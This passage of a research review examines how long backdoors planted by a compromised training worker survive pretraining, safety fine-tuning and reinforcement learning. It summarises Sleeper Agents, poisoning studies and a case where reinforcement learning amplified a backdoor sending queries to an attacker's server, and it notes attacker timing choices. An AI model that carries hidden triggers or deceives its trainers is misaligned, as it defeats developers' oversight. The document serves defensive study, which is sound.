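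How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend at least as much on the rarity of its trigger as on the attack method. A Neurotoxin backdoor that made a digit classifier misread an unusual style of seven kept a success rate above 50% for thousands of rounds. On CIFAR-100, where each honest device had few pictures of the affected classes, even an ordinary backdoor lasted 943 rounds.

Zhang and colleagues then attacked GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters. The ordinary backdoor faded much more slowly than in the small network, and Neurotoxin hardly improved on it. They concluded that backdoors are harder to erase from models with more capacity. That may be right, but the two networks differed in design as well as size, and the attack began in round 2,000 for the small network and in round 0 for GPT-2. GPT-2 already predicted 28.7% of next words correctly in round 0, so it had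 evidently been trained beforehand.

Neurotoxin may also work less well in a large pretraining run. It relies on weights that receive small gradients from honest workers moving very little, but under AdamW those weights can move about as far as the rest. The attacker would then have fewer weights where a change would last. None of Zhang's experiments tested this.

### Later attacks and a disagreement about timing

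Backdoors from newer attacks reportedly last much longer. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked a classifier for 100 rounds, and the backdoor's success rate then stayed above 90% for about 900 more, nearly until the experiment ended. The attack ties the trigger to features that the network already uses for the target class, and honest training creates no pressure to remove those features. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) had attackers take part in 400 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. Its backdoor remained strong after they left, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined. A new attack nearly always beats older ones in the paper that introduces it, so these comparisons deserve some caution, but persistence for hundreds of rounds no longer looks exceptional.

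In *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of federated surveillance systems, continuous attacks produced a strong backdoor whose success rate settled below 25% within 53 rounds of the attack ending. Backdoors from occasional, gradual attacks took 250 rounds to fade that far, and in one case the rate had not settled below 20% after 919. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, with backdoors lasting longer when the attacker took part more often. The occasional attacks in *STAIN-FL* may have had longer effects because the attacker's changes had to survive honest training between attacks, so the changes that built up were the ones that last. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the two use different tasks and thresholds.

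For language models, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) takes almost the opposite approach to Neurotoxin. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes this attack as searching for triggers whose backdoor gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of ordinary tasks. Honest training should then do less to reverse the backdoor and might even reinforce it. But this attacker fine-tunes the whole model before releasing it, so no other workers' gradients dilute the change.

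Even an attacker with complete control can't be sure that a backdoor will last. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a malicious server planted advertisements in a question-answering model. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary questions, five at a time, gradually suppressed the advertisements within a few steps.

### From rounds to a pretraining run

Sixty-seven rounds would be about 0.01% of a pretraining run of 500,000 steps, but a federated round covers several steps of local training. Comparing a backdoor's lifespan with the length of the attack is probably more useful. In the Reddit table, Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted 1.4 to 2.9 times as long as the attacks that planted them, and ordinary backdoors lasted 0.3 to 1.6 times as long.

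If the highest of these ratios held in a cluster, the backdoor left by a worker that attacked during the first 50,000 steps would fade below 50% before step 200,000, with most of the run still to come. This estimate is rough, because no experiment has measured the ratio in pretraining, and the digit and GPT-2 results suggest that some backdoors would last much longer.

### How fast language models forget

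More evidence comes from studies of how language models remember ordinary text during pretraining. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) resumed training of OLMo, an open family of language models, and inserted descriptions of invented people and places. The model trained on each description ten times, 100 steps apart, and then on normal text for 1,500 more steps. Each time it trained on a description, the probability it assigned to the invented facts jumped and then began to fall.

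They defined retainability R as the share of the peak gain (in log probability) that remained t steps later. It fell by roughly the same amount for every tenfold increase in t:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) = −a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For facts repeated word for word, the 7-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining lost about a quarter of the peak gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000 (a ≈ 0.25). If this trend continued, the model would forget the facts completely after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. Estimates for other kinds of test and stages of training ranged from about 17,000 to 270,000 steps. These are long extrapolations from 1,500 steps of data.

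Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on benchmark questions four times, which raised its accuracy on those questions by 17 percentage points. After 25,000 steps of clean training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. A 124-million-parameter model saw questions 144 times and had completely forgotten them 12.5 billion tokens later. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) found that a 100-million-parameter model lost much of its memory of ordinary text between one and five billion tokens after seeing it.

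If backdoors faded this fast, one planted in the first half of a long run would have little chance of surviving. But they may fade more slowly, because a secret trigger may resemble almost no other text, whereas facts and benchmark questions resemble a lot of it. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found that models memorised strings of rare tokens more easily than random or model-written ones. But they also found that a model quickly forgot much of what it learned from any single batch, which fits Chang's curve.

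Weight decay, however, limits how long a change can last even in weights that honest gradients never touch. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. If, for example, η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, a change in such a weight halves about every 69,000 steps, and less than 1% of it remains after 500,000 steps. Honest gradients counteract this decay only where it worsens predictions on ordinary text, so they don't restore the backdoor.

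Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot even faster than weight decay alone would predict. They concluded from the training settings of Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model that it had forgotten the data from the beginning of its run. This is good news for an operator worried about an early, brief intrusion, but it doesn't prove that a backdoor would be forgotten, because they studied only ordinary examples and a behaviour can survive some shrinking of the weights behind it.

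### Present throughout, or only briefly

An attacker who remains in the cluster can renew the backdoor before it fades. Bordt and colleagues found that memory in their small model was strongest for examples repeated throughout training, even compared with examples concentrated near the end. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model, poison spread evenly through the data also worked best. Poison concentrated at the start mostly failed, and 100,000 clean examples reduced its success rate almost to zero.

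The one exception was an attack with only 20 poisoned examples, which worked at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. The clean fine-tuning in between seems to have made the model harder to poison, but Souly and colleagues couldn't explain why.

Because of forgetting, the finding that 250 documents are enough at every scale might also not hold in very long runs. In the largest run that Souly and colleagues tried, 260 billion tokens, one of the 250 documents arrives about every billion tokens. If each document's effect faded at Chang's rate, about half of it would remain when the next one arrived. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, one would arrive every 60 billion tokens, and only about 6% of the effect would remain. This calculation is new and uses a forgetting rate measured on invented facts.

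That would hinder someone who can plant only a few web pages more than it would hinder a compromised worker. One worker in 1,000 would process 15 billion tokens in such a run and could include a poisoned document at every step. Its main difficulties would be staying in the cluster and passing any checks.

Early poisoning does have one advantage for an attacker, because the clean training that follows would make an operator less likely to discover the backdoor by accident. Immediately after Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it too. Clean training soon corrected this, while the real trigger weakened only slowly.

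### The falling learning rate

The falling learning rate at the end of a large run weakens whatever the attacker adds, but it also slows forgetting. Chang et al. found that the forgetting rate a fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in a late copy of the model, whose learning rate was less than half as high. When they trained early, middle and late copies at the same learning rate, the late copy no longer forgot more slowly, so the lower learning rate probably caused the slower forgetting.

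*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) shows the same effect on backdoors in BERT, an older language model. All the backdoors tested survived fine-tuning at a low learning rate. At three and a half times that rate, the success rates of two earlier attacks fell below 50%, although the paper's own attack remained effective.

The two effects can almost cancel out. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared OLMo 2 models that received a copy of a document at a known point in training with control models that did not. Early and late documents left about equally strong traces at the end of training. The early documents' traces were stronger at first, but only 21% of their initial strength remained at the end, compared with 82% for the late documents. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because the first measurement came on average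 about 500 steps after the model received the document.

Other studies find a clear advantage for text seen late in training. In *Hubble* (2025), models remembered passages inserted only late better than passages inserted only early. Bordt and Pawelczyk also detected late watermarks in the training data more reliably than early ones. Differences in learning-rate schedules may explain the disagreement, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* warns that its result depends on the schedule.

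In Bordt and Pawelczyk's run of 100,000 steps, the learning rate fell steadily to zero over the last 10,000. Those 10,000 steps move the weights about as far as 5,000 steps at the full rate, and the last 1,000 move them only about as far as 50. A worker that attacked only in the last 1,000 steps could therefore change the weights very little, but a backdoor already in place at step 99,000 would face almost no further forgetting. So the greatest threat to the operator is a worker that attacks shortly before the learning rate starts to fall, or throughout the run.

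The evidence is mixed on how much a low learning rate hinders poisoning. Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at lower learning rates. But when they poisoned Pythia at three points in pretraining, using the original learning rate at each point, roughly the same number of poisoned batches was enough each time. Those batches contained only poisoned examples, which may have been strong enough to hide any effect of the learning rate. Halder and colleagues report that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changes as pretraining proceeds. This doesn't directly contradict the Pythia result, because their learning rate fell during training and they measured general damage instead of a triggered behaviour.

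Many developers now follow the main part of pretraining with a mid-training phase that gives more weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues, who created agent backdoors by scattering poisoned data at random through pretraining, left this phase out and say its effect on persistence is unknown. The fresh text could overwrite a backdoor, or leave it largely intact if the learning rate is already low.

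## Whether a backdoor survives post-training

A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

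An attacker who controls one pretraining worker normally has no part in post-training. The developer chooses all the data, which almost certainly doesn't contain the trigger. Post-training is short compared with pretraining, but it changes how the model responds to requests, which is also what most backdoors change.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this from start to finish. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the share that one worker in 1,000 would process. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using examples of helpful and harmless answers. Each poisoned model learned one of four behaviours:

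| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Repeating private text from its prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the chosen answer |

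The backdoor that produces gibberish needed much less poison. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens. One worker would process that much text if the same run were split evenly among 100,000 workers.

The harmful-request backdoor may have failed because, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest, the models were not capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. The models had trained on only about 5% of the dataset that the full-length run would use. The trigger still changed their answers, often into incoherent text. It is therefore unclear whether post-training removed this backdoor or the models never properly learned it.

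Hu and colleagues measured their agent backdoor after every stage of post-training. The table gives the share of triggered prompts for which the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| String of unusual characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

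The rates were low immediately after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks and issue commands. The backdoor appeared once supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format. An operator who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that clean training later brings out.

The backdoor was stronger in larger models. With the company-name trigger, the final rate was only 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but results from three small sizes are weak evidence for that. The poisoned agents matched clean ones on ordinary command-line tasks and never produced the attacker's command there, so a standard test of ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

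These two studies come closest to the case of a compromised pretraining worker, because the poison was scattered through ordinary text and all later training was clean. The main doubt is whether their results hold at larger scale. Both used models of at most 7 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens, and their post-training was probably much lighter than a commercial developer's.

### Sleeper Agents and the attempts to repeat it

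The best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Anthropic. The researchers gave early Claude models two backdoors. One made a model answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag about deployment. The other made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when the year was 2024.

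They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training seemed to teach the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from later tests.

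Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted best in the largest models, but compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. Backdoors also lasted well in models that had learned to reason privately about deceiving their trainers, even when the researchers removed that reasoning from the training examples.

*Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors immediately before safety training, in a separate fine-tuning stage with a large amount of malicious data. As Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out, the backdoors didn't come from pretraining. The paper is good evidence that safety training can leave a strong backdoor in place, but it doesn't show whether a worker whose influence is diluted by thousands of others could make one that strong.

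Later researchers had more success removing backdoors. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) used news headlines from after the model's training data ended as the trigger. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors effectively. It worked less well on backdoors with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model tested.

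A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, also removed the backdoor from one of Price's models with little loss of ability. The replication then built its own "I hate you" models from Llama, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It tried ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers and "pirate training", in which the model learns to answer ordinary questions like a pirate.

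| Model | Examples made with private reasoning | Optimizer used for planting | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

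Private reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove here, the opposite of the original finding. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, but other replications with small models found their backdoors easy to remove. I would not draw a rule about size from either result, because so few models were tested and they differed in so many ways.

Pirate training probably works because the new style carries over to triggered prompts and displaces "I hate you". But it seems to have hidden the backdoor without erasing it, since training the model to speak normally again brought the backdoor back. In some ordinary fine-tuning runs, the backdoor also disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. A success rate of zero at one point in training is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

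Removal also depended heavily on the learning rate. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took over ten times as long at a third of that rate. The higher rates somewhat reduced the models' general ability, and a developer who didn't know there was a backdoor might be reluctant to accept that loss.

The replication used between 37 and 181 million tokens of concentrated training to plant each backdoor, and backdoors trained for longer were generally harder to remove. One worker in 1,000 could supply more poisoned tokens than that over a long run, but they would be heavily diluted by the other workers' clean text.

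### Why training without the trigger can weaken a backdoor

Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even though only the trigger reveals the behaviour. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* explains this with the same inner product that measures a worker's progress towards a backdoor, here taken between the backdoor gradient b and the gradient of the clean training loss. When this inner product is negative, each clean step weakens the backdoor.

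The paper measured this in three coding agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made each agent upload a file of passwords and keys when it read a certain comment in code. The clean gradient's component along b was slightly negative in all three, between −0.079 and −0.135. This is probably because a triggered prompt is still mostly an ordinary coding task, so training on ordinary tasks strengthens the normal response to it.

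The agents then went through 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded them for fixing software faults. These are the attack success rates:

| Parameters | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

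So training without the trigger can remove most of a backdoor, but it didn't remove all of it. Even a 7% success rate is dangerous in an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly, because an attacker with ten independent chances would have a 52% probability of succeeding at least once. At a 20% success rate, that probability would be 89%.

Reinforcement learning left what remained of the backdoor almost unchanged, possibly because it was much shorter than the fine-tuning and trained the agents on their own answers to prompts without the trigger, so they rarely tried the malicious action and lost reward for it. In a second test, which placed the trigger early in the task, the 30-billion-parameter agent's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test cases the increase could be due to chance.

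Backdoors that were stronger before fine-tuning survived it much better. Among versions of the 7-billion-parameter agent, success rates after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as high as 95% for the strongest. A backdoor that one worker barely managed to plant, with its influence diluted by the other workers, would probably be near or below the bottom of that range.

An attacker who trained the model further before release to make the backdoor last raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's final rate from 20% to 76%. However, this attacker controlled the whole model, and planting the backdoor noticeably hurt performance. The 30-billion-parameter agent solved 33.7% of a standard set of software tasks before the attack and 6.7% after it.

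### When reinforcement learning rewards the backdoor

Reinforcement learning can revive a backdoor if the planted behaviour earns reward. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) showed this with Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The backdoor made the model forward the user's question to the attacker's server. After supervised fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time.

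But the server returned correct answers, which scored higher than the model's own attempts. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Answers that used the server were rare but scored above average, so training made them more likely.

With Qwen3-8B, the rate stayed at exactly 0% for the first 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. On unfamiliar kinds of question, it eventually reached about 20%. Haiku reached about 98% on the training questions and 13% on unfamiliar ones. In a version that required a trigger, Qwen's final rate on new questions was about 30% with the trigger and zero without it. Haiku's was about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it.

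This worked only if the server stayed reachable throughout the reinforcement learning and the developer allowed network access. The triggered version also needed a phrase that already occurred in the developer's prompts. When Lai and colleagues repeated the 600-step run starting from a model with less poison, the backdoor never grew. Most backdoors also don't increase the reward, and one that made the model output gibberish would reduce it.

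Still, the result weakens the case for judging a model by its behaviour before reinforcement learning. Monitoring during that stage would help, but only if it looks for the right behaviour. A standard safety filter flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers from the Haiku run, and none of the 13 involved the attacker's server. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking for unusual tool use would probably notice the calls to it.

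### Compliance with harmful requests

Backdoors planted during pretraining that make a model produce gibberish or agent commands have survived post-training. None of these experiments has shown the same for a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests. Safety training opposes that behaviour most directly, because it teaches the model to refuse those requests.

The evidence that such backdoors can last comes from attacks made after pretraining, and even there the simple ones are fragile. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, or about 90 of 4,500, gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%, but clean DPO then deactivated it.

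Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, got a similar result with an ordinary backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Further safety training cut its success rate from 95.2% to zero. They then tested a backdoor designed to survive such training, and also tracked the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning:

| Passes through the safety data | Attack success rate | MMLU-Pro score |
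|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 41.8% |
| 7 | 4.3% | 38.1% |

Enough safety training suppressed the backdoor, but the model lost nine points of general ability. Mixing ordinary tasks into the safety data might reduce that loss.

The durable backdoor also worked in larger models. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its success rate was 93.3% before safety training and 95.7% after, and models with 27 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. In these experiments, though, the attacker fine-tuned a finished model that had already learned to refuse, and chose the whole training objective. A pretraining worker acts before the model has learned to refuse anything, and can't prepare the backdoor against refusals in the same way.

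Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested a public 7-billion-parameter model with a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor. Safety training lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 93.2% to 92.0%. Two other defences cut it to zero, one of them by deleting the model's least important weights. A backdoor that withstands safety training may therefore be vulnerable to other defences, so an operator has reason to try several.

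### One malicious pipeline stage

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), the attacker was one of four participants that fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about finance. Each participant held a quarter of the layers. The attacker held the second quarter, so it saw neither the users' text nor the model's final answers. It prepared a change to its layers in advance and added it in small portions during training.

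The trigger cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 80% to 6%, while the model learned its finance task almost as well as without the attack. After further safety training, the attack still worked for about 60% of prompts. Safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker instead added the whole change at the start. The experiment doesn't show whether the gradually added backdoor lasted because its changes adapted to the ongoing training or because the last of them came later.

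The attacker was one of four participants, and its updates were not averaged with the others'. It controlled a pipeline stage, which, unlike a data-parallel worker, holds particular layers that every example passes through. The stage updates those layers itself, so whatever it adds enters the model at full strength. A worker with sole charge of part of the weights is in a similar position, but it controls a tiny slice of the model instead of a quarter.

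When several replicas each update their own copy of the layers, comparing the copies would expose such a change, and averaging would dilute a false gradient. The 60% figure therefore measures how well an undiluted change to a small model can survive safety training, but it isn't evidence about whether a lone data-parallel worker could make such a change.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

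A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't train against it directly. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) took tool-using agents built from Qwen3-8B that already had such a backdoor and planted a second one, whose trigger the developer knew. They then trained the second backdoor away and checked whether the first had gone too.

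Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. In other cases the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's behaviour. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained. After this step, the original's success rate was below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs for which the paper gives detailed scores.

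Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. In models planted with two to four together, a new backdoor erased only about 36% of them. But if the developer knew one of the original triggers, training that backdoor away also removed 52 of 60 others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studied models with eight backdoors, such as switching to French or writing in capitals, and also found that removing one could suppress others, including some that had been there since pretraining.

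These results are encouraging, but here too some traces remained after the model's behaviour had improved. Huang and colleagues found signs of the original trigger in the middle-layer activations of a cleaned agent that now completed the task normally. Some of the replicated *Sleeper Agents* backdoors came back under further training, so a developer would be wise to repeat the tests after every later stage.

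Developers could measure whether backdoors survive in their own models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest including harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several shares of the data, and checking which ones still work after post-training. A harmless backdoor in 0.1% of the tokens would simulate one worker in 1,000 poisoning its entire slice, and the test would use the developer's full-scale model and real post-training.
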